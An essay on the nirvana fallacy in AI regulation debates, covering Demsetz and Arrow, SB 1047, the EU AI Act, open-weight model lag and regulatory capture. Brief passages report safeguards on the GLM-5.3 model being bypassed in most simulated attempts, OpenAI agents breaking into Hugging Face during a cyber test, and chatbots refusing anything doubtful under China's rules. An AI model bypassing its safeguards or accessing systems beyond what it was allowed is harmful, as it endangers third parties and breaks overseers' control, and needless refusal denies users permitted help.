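# The nirvana fallacy in AI regulation debates

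## What the nirvana fallacy is and when the charge is fair

In 2024 several members of Congress objected to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, partly because it largely ignored other risks such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. That objection resembles the nirvana fallacy, the error of rejecting a real option because it falls short of an unavailable ideal. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) compared the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

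People on both sides of the debate over AI law accuse others of the nirvana fallacy. Supporters of a bill make the charge against critics who seem to want a perfect law or none, while opponents make it against anyone who finds a flaw in the market and assumes a government would do better. Jiawei Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) explicitly names the fallacy in making the second charge about AI policy, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same charge about laws on new technology in general. Most participants, including Lessig, never use the phrase, so one has to look at how an argument works to identify the fallacy. Its workings are easiest to see in the economics paper where the idea began.

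### Demsetz against Arrow

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the American economist Harold Demsetz criticized a "nirvana approach" to public policy, which later economists renamed the nirvana fallacy. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which asked whether perfect competition puts the right amount of money and talent into invention.

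Arrow's answer was no. In today's terms he was describing a market failure, a case where private incentives give a worse result for society than some other allocation would. The textbook case is pollution, where the firm does not pay for the harm it does to others. Invention produces information, which costs very little to pass on, so society gains most from an invention when everyone can use it for free. But an inventor who gives it away earns nothing. An inventor who charges for it shuts some users out, and still cannot charge for all of it, because using an idea tends to reveal it. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Research is also risky and hard to insure. Arrow concluded that a free market would underinvest in it "(as compared with an ideal)", and that an optimal allocation would require finance from the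 government or some other body outside the profit system.

Demsetz granted that the market falls short of the ideal, but he denied that anyone could tell from this whether something else would do better. Someone who follows the nirvana approach compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap, and declares the arrangement inefficient. Demsetz's alternative, the comparative institution approach, is to compare real arrangements with one another, each with its faults and costs. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a 2019 speech on financial regulation, Hester Peirce illustrated the mistake with a story from the economist George Stigler. A judge at an opera contest hears the first of two singers, notices some flaws, and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

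Demsetz thought the nirvana approach especially prone to three errors, and he found all of them in Arrow.

Demsetz called one fallacy "the grass is always greener". Arrow had argued from the market's faults to the need for public finance, and the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* quotes Demsetz's reply that nobody can establish the superiority of government finance by examining only the free market. Arrow looks less guilty than the retellings suggest. In his last pages, he asked how a government would decide what to spend and how it would keep researchers efficient, and he cited an argument that governments too are biased against risky inventions. He also pointed out that universities, governments and private individuals already carried out most basic research, so public finance had a record to examine. Demsetz acknowledged some of this but complained that it never led Arrow to reconsider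 his verdict on the market. The complaint is logically fair, but that is a smaller fault than ignoring the problems of public finance altogether.

The "free lunch" error is to ignore the cost of running a market. Arrow's ideal economy had markets in what he called commodity-options, contracts to deliver, say, a quantity of wheat only if the rains are good. With a contract for every eventuality, firms could pass their risks to whoever was most willing to carry them. Real economies lack most of these markets, and Arrow called the result nonoptimal. Demsetz answered that markets cost something to run. If running one costs more than people would gain by trading the risk, an economy wastes nothing by going without it.

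The argument depends on that "if", and Demsetz supposed that the cost was higher without measuring it. The Fraser Institute goes further and calls the absence of these markets a market success, which does not follow either. A market may be missing because it would cost more than it is worth, or because nobody who could create it could collect enough of the benefit, which is close to Arrow's original worry about invention.

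The "people could be different" fallacy is the error of blaming an institution for human nature. Arrow had observed that fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires and can even reward arson, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers therefore limit what they cover, and some risks stay uninsured. Demsetz considered moral hazard a cost like any other and compared it to the cost of mining iron ore, in a passage the Fraser Institute reproduces. Mining companies leave some ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. Insurance would be complete if policyholders stayed careful, but that compares real insurance with a world of more careful people, which no proposed reform would create. Demsetz added that government employees dislike risk much as everyone else does, and that politicians particularly dislike the risk of losing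 office.

That remark raises the topic of government failure, in which public intervention misses its aim or does net harm because of ignorance, short horizons or pressure from interest groups. Demsetz's example was the American postal service. He thought a better one was technically possible and economically promising, but politicians held back because they feared losing votes if postal workers were laid off. Regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are bent to serve the firms they exist to restrain, can also lead to government failure. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* mentions a case that at least resembles capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the entry of new airlines, which must have benefited the existing ones.

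### Some neighbours of the fallacy

People often answer a critic of an imperfect law with the proverb that the perfect is the enemy of the good, which goes back to Voltaire. The proverb is advice about when to settle, and it is sometimes bad advice. A legislator who rejects a weak bill because a stronger one really can pass next year commits no fallacy, even if she goes against the proverb. The proverb also applies only if the proposed law is good, which the critic may deny.

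The nirvana fallacy differs from a false dilemma, which omits a real option rather than adding an unrealistic one. "Pass this bill or accept catastrophe" is a false dilemma if another bill, or ordinary negligence law, would also reduce the danger. Someone can present a false dilemma while correctly accusing an opponent of the nirvana fallacy.

Having an ideal is also fine. Peirce stresses that Demsetz allowed ideals as a source of standards for judging practical alternatives. The economist Ronald Coase was more suspicious. Daniel Cole's *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* reproduces a passage in which Coase granted that thinking about an optimal system may suggest improvements, but called its general influence "pernicious" because it drew economists away from asking how the alternatives would work in practice. Someone who says that SB 1047 ought to cover more risks, but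 supports it anyway, is using an ideal harmlessly.

Demsetz's advice to pick the real arrangement that diverges least from the ideal can still mislead, because meeting more of the ideal's conditions doesn't always make people better off. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published this idea in 1956 as the theory of the second best. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* explains that when an ideal outcome requires several conditions and something blocks one of them, it is in general no longer best to satisfy the rest. For example, a monopolist restricts output to keep prices up, and if it also pollutes, lower output means less pollution. Breaking up the monopoly brings the economy closer to the textbook ideal on one count, but it leaves people worse off if the pollution is bad enough and nobody can tax it.

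David Wiens, in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem extends well beyond economics. The theorem removes the presumption that partial steps toward an ideal help, though it does not show that they usually backfire. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tentatively suggests that the presumption might be restored by describing outcomes only in terms of features that are valuable in themselves and always better to have more of. Perhaps the best achievable outcome would then be the one closest to the ideal. The provisions of a law rarely meet those conditions. An audit requirement, for example, is valuable for its effects, so a bill with six of the ideal law's ten provisions is not necessarily six tenths as good, or good at all. Someone who defends an imperfect bill as better than nothing therefore needs an argument just as much as someone who rejects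 it for being imperfect.

### A comparison in numbers

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose a technology would cause 100 units of expected harm without any law, and a law's net benefit is the harm it removes minus its cost.

| Option | Harm removed | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal law | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Actual bill | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Actual bill, if it costs more | 20 | 25 | −5 |

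A critic can correctly say that the actual bill leaves four fifths of the harm in place and falls 73 short of the ideal law. But if the ideal law is not available, the choice is between 12 with the bill and 0 without it, so the bill is better. Rejecting it because it falls short of the ideal is the nirvana fallacy.

Suppose instead that the bill costs 25. It still removes 20 worth of harm, so passing it leaves society 5 worse off than doing nothing. Rejecting it is therefore not a fallacy, even if the critic complains about the same gaps in the same words. The two cases differ in whether the cost exceeds the break-even point of 20, not in the bill's distance from the ideal, and we can calculate that point without considering the ideal law.

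Availability also comes in degrees. Suppose a better bill would remove 40 at a cost of 10, for a net benefit of 30, but passing the weak bill now would rule it out. Holding out has the higher expected benefit if the chance of getting the better bill exceeds 12/30, or 40 percent, ignoring any harm done during the wait. A critic who thinks the chance is 60 percent and a supporter who thinks it is 10 percent disagree about politics, and neither has made a mistake in logic.

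### Three questions for testing the charge

The example suggests three questions to ask when someone accuses a critic of the nirvana fallacy. Is the critic comparing the rejected option with an attainable alternative? Has the critic considered the drawbacks of both? Is the objection that the option is imperfect, or that it would do more harm than good?

Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) questions whether critics of the RAISE Act, a New York bill on catastrophic AI risk, had an attainable alternative. The critics preferred a federal law. Salib answered that this makes sense only for someone who can say what the better law would contain and has reason to expect Congress to offer it, and he saw little argument for either. He thought the real alternative to the bill was no AI safety law anywhere in the United States. That claim, made in June 2025,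 is now out of date because California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. The real alternatives to the next bill will therefore be different.

In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Reed Albergotti (2025) asked whether the unintended consequences of technology are worse than those of regulation. Whatever one thinks of his answer, the question is properly comparative. Peirce asks her own agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to make a similar comparison by identifying the problem, describing a baseline (what would happen without the proposed rule), and looking honestly at the costs and benefits of each possible solution, including market solutions.

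The line between imperfection and net harm is the hardest of the three to apply. Salib noticed that many complaints about the RAISE Act, such as vague terms and an overstretched attorney general, become objections to any law. He is right that these complaints cannot show that one bill is worse than another. They can still matter to the choice between a bill and no bill, because drawbacks that every law has still count. In the invented example, they could make up the whole 25. Both the critic who raises these drawbacks and the supporter who dismisses them have to say roughly how large they are.

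In their letter, the members of Congress complained that SB 1047 left some risks uncovered. This complaint fails the test because they named no attainable bill that would do better and gave no reason why acting on catastrophic risks would make the others worse. California legislators had in any case introduced over 50 AI bills that year, many aimed at the risks the letter listed. But the members also wrote that SB 1047 would discourage developers from releasing models openly, by making them liable for other people's misuse. That objection passes the test because it is a claim of net harm. Lessig replied that the members had misread the bill, which is the right kind of reply to such a claim. He said elsewhere that every bill is imperfect, but he did not use that point to answer this objection.

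The charge also applies to Demsetz's own 1967 article on why societies develop private property, published two years before his attack on Arrow. As Cole tells it, Demsetz examined at length what it would cost a community to regulate land or game held in common, including the trouble that holdouts could cause. He assumed that every member had to consent to any new rule, which Cole finds highly unrealistic and which makes regulating the commons look very expensive. Demsetz then concluded in favour of private ownership without estimating the cost of switching to it. Cole calls the article a perfect example of the nirvana approach, though it is perhaps more exactly a case of the "grass is always greener" fallacy, with private property in the role that government had in Arrow's argument. Cole claims only that the analysis was insufficient to support the conclusion, not that Demsetz was wrong about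 the merits of private property.

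## The objection that a law would miss the most dangerous actors

Critics of AI laws often point to a coverage gap: the dangerous developers, models or uses that a law does not reach. SB 1047 would have exempted models that were cheap to train, the EU AI Act exempts military uses, and neither would do much to stop someone who downloads a model and ignores the law. Few people deny that such gaps exist, but there is disagreement about what they prove, and the answer depends partly on the details of the two laws.

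### What the two laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (adapted it through further training) would have taken on a developer's duties if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor.

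Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety plan that explained its tests. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

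The attorney general could sue. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Two lesser-known provisions extended beyond the big developers. Cloud companies had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut that customer off. Employees of covered developers could also report a dangerous model to the state even if the model fell below the thresholds. But the bill's duties applied only to nongovernmental bodies, and they did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

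Late amendments had weakened the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, complained that the state could now use it only after something really bad had happened. That slightly overstates the limit, since the final text still let the attorney general act on an imminent threat and ask a court for an injunction. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the legislature did not override the veto.

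The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's computing threshold, and sets no minimum cost. Foreign companies that sell into the EU must also comply.

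The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state or a private company runs it. It also exempts free and open-source systems, unless their use is high-risk or banned, or the Act requires their operators to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Developers of open-source general-purpose models can skip some technical documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk, so the Act still covers the most capable open models.

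The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since August 2026, though the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk uses.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the objection goes like this:

- The law leaves out some dangerous actors.
- Those actors are the main danger.
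- So the law is not worth its cost.

The first premise is true of nearly every law. The claim about the main danger is empirical and harder to settle. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true.

The invented bill from the earlier example removed 20 of 100 units of harm at a cost of 8. If actors outside its reach cause 70 of those 100 units, the bill can reduce only the other 30. But if it still removes 20 of them, society is still 12 units better off. A large coverage gap limits how much harm a law can prevent, but it doesn't show that the law's costs exceed its benefits.

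The bill could still leave society worse off if it increases harm outside its reach. If it drives developers or users to uncovered models, and this adds 15 units of harm, the net loss is 3 units. Complacency could also produce a net loss, if passing the bill causes legislators to drop another measure worth more than 12 units. A critic therefore needs to show displacement, complacency or a high cost, and not just point to the remaining 70 units of harm.

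### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill targeted, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". In the next paragraph, he complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Despite its title, JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) opened by reporting that Newsom had found the bill not broad enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, protested in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that, according to the message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

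The two complaints are compatible, though. A law that required muzzles for heavy dogs would be too narrow, because it would miss vicious small dogs, and too broad, because it would cover gentle large ones. Read charitably, Newsom was arguing that the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The complaint about breadth is the weaker half of the objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, replied that the bill concerned whether a model was safe to release, not what it was used for. A company that then used the model for customer service would have had nothing further to do. He also argued that regulating by use cannot prevent catastrophes, because people can use a sufficiently capable general model for anything once they have it.

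The complaint about narrowness is stronger. Somebody might one day train a cheap model that is very good at a dangerous task such as designing pathogens, and the $100 million floor would have excluded that model until the legislature acted. Newsom gave no example and wrote only that such models "may emerge". If he was right, that is a reason to add small models to the law, but it hardly seems a reason to leave out the large ones.

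Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's claim that he vetoed the bill because it did not go far enough. He thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. Weeks before the veto, Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect". Wiener added that the governor's office had not raised the veto message's criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. Mowshowitz found only one commentator, Dean Ball, who thought at least some of the message was sincere. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that also selects models by the computing power used to train them, which does not suggest that he vetoed the earlier bill because of its threshold.

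An insincere argument can still be sound, but the governor's sincerity matters here because one of the test questions is about attainable alternatives. If no broader bill was on offer, the veto left both large and small models uncovered by such a law. Wiener slightly overstated the result when he said that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan told Marcus that AI developers, like everyone else, already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, and that SB 1047 mostly made this clear. But that duty existed with or without the bill, so the veto did nothing to close the gap that Newsom complained of.

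### Howard's dilemma

Jeremy Howard of the AI lab Answer.AI made a more technical version of the objection in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). Writing in June 2024 about an earlier draft of SB 1047, he argued that the bill would cover almost no large models, and that if legislators or courts fixed this, it would block all large open-source ones.

The first half of the dilemma depends on the draft's definition of an AI model as a system that infers how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". Developers spend more than 99 percent of their computing power on a base model, which only predicts missing words. Howard thought a base model influences nothing by itself and so falls outside the definition. A finished product such as a chatbot does influence things, but the fine-tuning that produced it used too little computing power to reach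 the threshold, so the law would cover neither the base model nor the product.

This reading seems strained. The final bill kept similar wording in its definition of AI, but it also referred to people fine-tuning a covered model, which makes sense only if the model was already covered before the fine-tuning. Howard reported in an update that a California legislative committee attributed the problem to an error in the definition. A drafting error is a reason to amend a bill, and legislators still had two months to do so.

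The other half of the dilemma is more serious. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can retrain it. Howard's example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that gave the Communist Party's line on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Outsiders fine-tuned it in about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version gave quite different answers. Howard argued that if a few hours of work can undo a developer's precautions, no developer can promise that an open model will stay safe, so a law that requires such a promise bans open models.

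The final bill demanded less than that. It required reasonable care, and it required a shutdown switch only for copies that the developer controlled. The California Assembly committee that analysed the bill assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". But the bill required developers to consider what others might do to a model after release. If a model could help someone build a weapon, and strangers could easily remove its safeguards, the developer might well have had to keep the weights private. So Howard was right that the bill could block an open model, but it would have blocked only those that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which was its purpose. Someone who thinks the benefits of open models outweigh that risk has a real objection to SB 1047, but it is no longer an objection about whom the law would cover.

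Howard, unlike Newsom, offered a specific alternative. He wanted legislators to regulate the deployment of AI systems, such as chatbots and other products, and leave the release of weights alone. His argument therefore compares SB 1047 with another policy, one that would spare open-source developers. But that policy would miss more criminals, because a person who runs a downloaded model at home for an illegal purpose will not submit it for testing. Howard pointed out that crimes committed with AI are already illegal, but prosecution comes after the harm, and SB 1047 addressed harms so large that acting afterward would be too late.

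### Criminals, foreign developers and armies

Criminals use AI models that others have trained, and SB 1047 put its duties on the developers who train $100 million models. The common objection that criminals would ignore a law on AI is therefore mistaken about who has to obey it. A pharmacist's duty to lock up opioids similarly does not depend on thieves obeying the law. Wiener told KQED that people already attempt the harms listed in the bill, and that the question was whether large models should make them "even easier and smoother".

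Foreign developers are a harder case. California could in principle have enforced its rules against a foreign company that did business in the state, and the duties on cloud companies would have covered foreign customers who rented computing power there. Neither would have done much about a laboratory that trains a model in China and posts the weights online.

In Europe, civil society groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights have objected that the AI Act's exemption for national security leaves people unprotected where the state has most power over them, for instance in surveillance. They may well be right that the exemption covers some of the worst uses. But they have mostly asked for it to be narrowed rather than for the Act to be dropped, so they are not committing the nirvana fallacy. How much narrower it could be is a legal question. The EU's treaties leave national security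 to the member states, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

### Where the danger is

The claim that the main danger lies with developers the law would not cover is partly testable, because several groups measure how far downloadable "open-weight" models trail the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and found the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Private models may have reached those scores earlier, so the true lag could be longer.

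The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity than it was for Kimi. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open one was the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put their lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. There is less sign that the gap is closing on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

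These figures don't correspond exactly to the coverage gap. They give no information about small models, which were Newsom's worry, and the law can reach some open models, such as Amazon's. Still, they suggest that a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model from a leading company, which a law can reach, and then within months in a model that anyone can download.

A law that binds only the leaders therefore gains time, and the value of that time depends on how people use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which had announced a model with unusual skill at cyberattacks about five months earlier. The company at first gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Then GLM-5.3 arrived with similar skills, and simple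 techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so its account should be read with some caution. But Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

The critics have a fair case that much of the danger from deliberate misuse will lie in models that a state law can't reach. But the evidence suggests that much of the danger from accidents lies in models the law can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI is a legitimate company, and the kind of developer that SB 1047 was written for.

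### When a partial law backfires

A law on the leading developers could increase the danger from those it doesn't cover. If closed models become harder to misuse, some people will switch to open ones. Those models are several months weaker, so the switch may cancel some of the law's benefit but is unlikely to turn it into a loss. It would be worse if the developers themselves moved, taking talent and money to places with no rules. The president of the California Chamber of Commerce claimed something close to this in the CalChamber statement on the veto, saying that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation" and put the state's lead at "tremendous risk". The statement gave no estimate of either. Marcus predicted, also without much evidence, that no major company would leave. Because the bill was vetoed, neither prediction was tested.

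On cost, the Assembly committee argued that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Supporters of the bill liked this point, but if the companies were already taking the precautions, the bill would have changed little as well as cost them little. Its remaining benefit would have been to prevent them from quietly stopping, which matters a good deal if one agrees with Wiener that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

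Marcus shared Newsom's worry that the bill could cause complacency, but unlike Newsom, he supported it. He thought the bill was too narrow, and he expected that if it passed, legislators would be tempted to say "Great, AI has been taken care of". He supported it partly because he feared that defeat would do more damage, since people would conclude that the big technology companies always win and nobody would bother to try again.

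Both effects are guesses about psychology, and there is some evidence on each. Newsom said in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, so California's legislators could evidently consider several AI laws at once. SB 53 did not keep New York and Illinois from passing their own laws. The evidence also weighs against Marcus's fear, since California legislators tried again and succeeded within a year. However, Newsom said he was worried about the public's sense of security, which none of this evidence measures.

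## Whether governments would do better than markets

A law that applies to the right developers can still do harm if the government enforcing it does a worse job than the companies would have done alone. Two short arguments dominate this part of the debate. The market failure argument is that AI firms do not bear all of the harm they may cause, so the government should step in. The government failure argument is that governments are short-sighted and open to capture, so they should leave the firms alone.

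The two starting points are plausible and compatible. A company that releases a dangerous model will not pay for most of the damage, and a politician who ignores the danger may be out of office before the harm occurs. But each argument covers only one of the two institutions.

### Zhang's essay, by its own standard

Zhang wrote *Nirvana AI Governance* mostly against people who argue from market failure, and sorted their mistakes under Demsetz's three headings.

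Zhang finds the "grass is always greener" error in calls for human oversight of AI and in proposals for licences and audits. Some people want oversight because AI systems make mistakes, but never ask whether humans would make more. Zhang blames this partly on "algorithm aversion", a tendency to prefer a person's decision to a better one by a machine. To show that human intervention can backfire, Zhang cites Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of a black George Washington and a woman as pope after Google trained it to be inclusive. Supporters of licences and audits point to the profit motive of AI companies, but they also need to explain why a government would do better when it lacks technical expertise, gathers information badly and reacts slowly.

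The "free lunch" example is China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Article 4 lists the kinds of content that AI services must not produce, and Zhang reads it as demanding zero risk. Providers can't meet that standard, so they make their chatbots refuse anything doubtful, and users don't get answers they wanted.

Zhang places proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth under "people could be different", because people speak carelessly all the time and models learn from what people write. Zhang also places some explainability rules there, because they require a machine to reveal how it reached a decision, while a human judge or loan officer can give respectable reasons that may not be the real ones.

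The point about explainability is good, though Zhang names no law that demands full explanations. The other points are weaker. The law already requires doctors and advertisers to be truthful about some things, so one could propose a similar duty for chatbots without assuming a world free of careless speech. China's list includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, and its drafters may have wanted chatbots to refuse a great deal, in which case they knowingly accepted that drawback. No law made Google train Gemini the way it did, so that example counts against a private company's judgment at least as much as against human oversight.

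Zhang says the essay criticizes how people reason and does not reject any particular proposal. But Zhang also predicts that AI companies, "under sufficient market forces", will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". By Zhang's own standard, this prediction should be checked against how real markets handle those risks. Zhang says that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement. A chatbot that invents court cases will lose customers among lawyers. But someone who uses a model for spreadsheets cannot tell whether it would also help a stranger make a pathogen, and would get no worse service if it did. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company. Market forces are weakest for harms like these, so by stipulating "sufficient" market forces, Zhang assumes the point in dispute. Zhang gives no evidence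 on this point, such as how well companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments.

### The exchange over Tabarrok's essay

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) developed the argument from government failure in more detail in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expected politicians to ignore it, much as they have neglected climate change and public debt. He also expected governments to keep racing one another for military AI however they regulate private companies. He noted that governments restricted civilian nuclear power but still built nuclear weapons.

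Tabarrok granted that private incentives are "far from perfect", but he asked for a reason to believe that governments can "reliably improve" them. The argument from market failure lacks such a reason. His best evidence that governments may fail to do so is the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American law. Environmentalists fought for it, but it now delays solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

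Two commenters questioned what this example proves. One, tlevin, asked why AI laws should turn out like that act rather than like the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded gasoline, which tlevin considers successes. The other, Mjreard, said that governments will regulate AI in any case, so the choice is between flawed rules with some good ideas and flawed rules without any. If that is right, Tabarrok was comparing regulation with an option that isn't available.

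In the comments on Tabarrok's essay on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, asked Tabarrok what would happen without regulation. He said that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, and want to try it because they think the world is in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts arguments of this kind. He replied that people who expect disaster should be careful not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are wrong. He said strong regulation might itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo answered that by this reasoning nobody should operate on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

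Whether the comparison with surgery holds depends on the size of the risks. Ngo contrasted people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent with people who put it above 80. Suppose strict regulation removes a quarter of the existing danger and adds 5 percentage points of its own. For someone who starts at 80 percent, it removes 20 points and adds 5, so it looks like surgery on a dying patient. For someone who starts at 10 percent, it removes 2.5 points and adds 5, so it looks like a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably have recovered. They disagree about how large the existing danger is, and neither is comparing regulation with an ideal.

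Kokotajlo also said that he did not want more regulation of every kind. He had come to think that some proposals would most likely lead to regulatory capture. His minimum demand was that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do. That is closer to gathering information than to intervening, and Ngo's objection has much less force against it.

A commenter called cousin_it asked: if governments can't handle existential risk because they care only about their own borders and terms of office, why trust firms that care only about next quarter's profit? Tabarrok answered that firms take the future into account better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer won't ruin the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm.

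This is a good answer to the complaint about next quarter's profit, but it depends on the farmer owning the soil. If his pesticides poison a river downstream, the farm may sell for just as much, unless the buyer expects to pay for the damage. The harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall mostly on people outside the company, and a bankrupt company cannot pay out more than it has. Tabarrok conceded in the same reply that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", and asked again whether government could improve them. Both his case against regulation and the case for it are incomplete until someone answers that question.

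### Capture

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as saying that companies have more reason than consumers to influence a rule, because companies' stakes are concentrated and consumers' are dispersed. Suppose a rule moves one dollar a year from each of 100 million people to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year, enough to fund a lot of lobbying, while few people would write a letter to save a dollar. Stigler therefore thought capture was the predictable result of regulation. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials often depend on companies for expertise and may hope to work for them later.

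*Law Proofing the Future* warns that rushing to protect the public from AI invites regulatory capture, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms they regulate. The knowledge gap is a problem for markets too, since if officials cannot judge a model's safety without the developer's help, most customers can't either.

In Stigler's case, established companies want strict rules because they keep out new rivals. Some opponents of SB 1047 saw the bill this way. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes one who called it a "play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". Yet OpenAI and Google, which sold closed models, opposed the bill, as did Meta, which released its models openly. After the late amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed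 its drawbacks. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill.

Most of the big closed developers opposed the bill, which suggests they did not expect it to help them. It could still have favored them if its costs hurt small companies more. But few small companies could have afforded to train or fine-tune a model expensive enough for the bill to cover.

There is better evidence of companies trying to weaken rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked about the goals of AI regulation, showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

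| Channel of industry influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared industry capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

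The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The country the experts described also had no law on such models yet, so there were few rules to capture. The counts are best read as a list of what informed people worried about in early 2024.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms. However, one of the most common categories covers companies breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. This may be seriously wrong, but a company can break a law without having influenced the people who wrote it.

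The EU AI Act is a more useful case because the lobbying left records and the law passed. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Others described efforts to raise the computing threshold for the most advanced models and to widen the exemption for open-source ones. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

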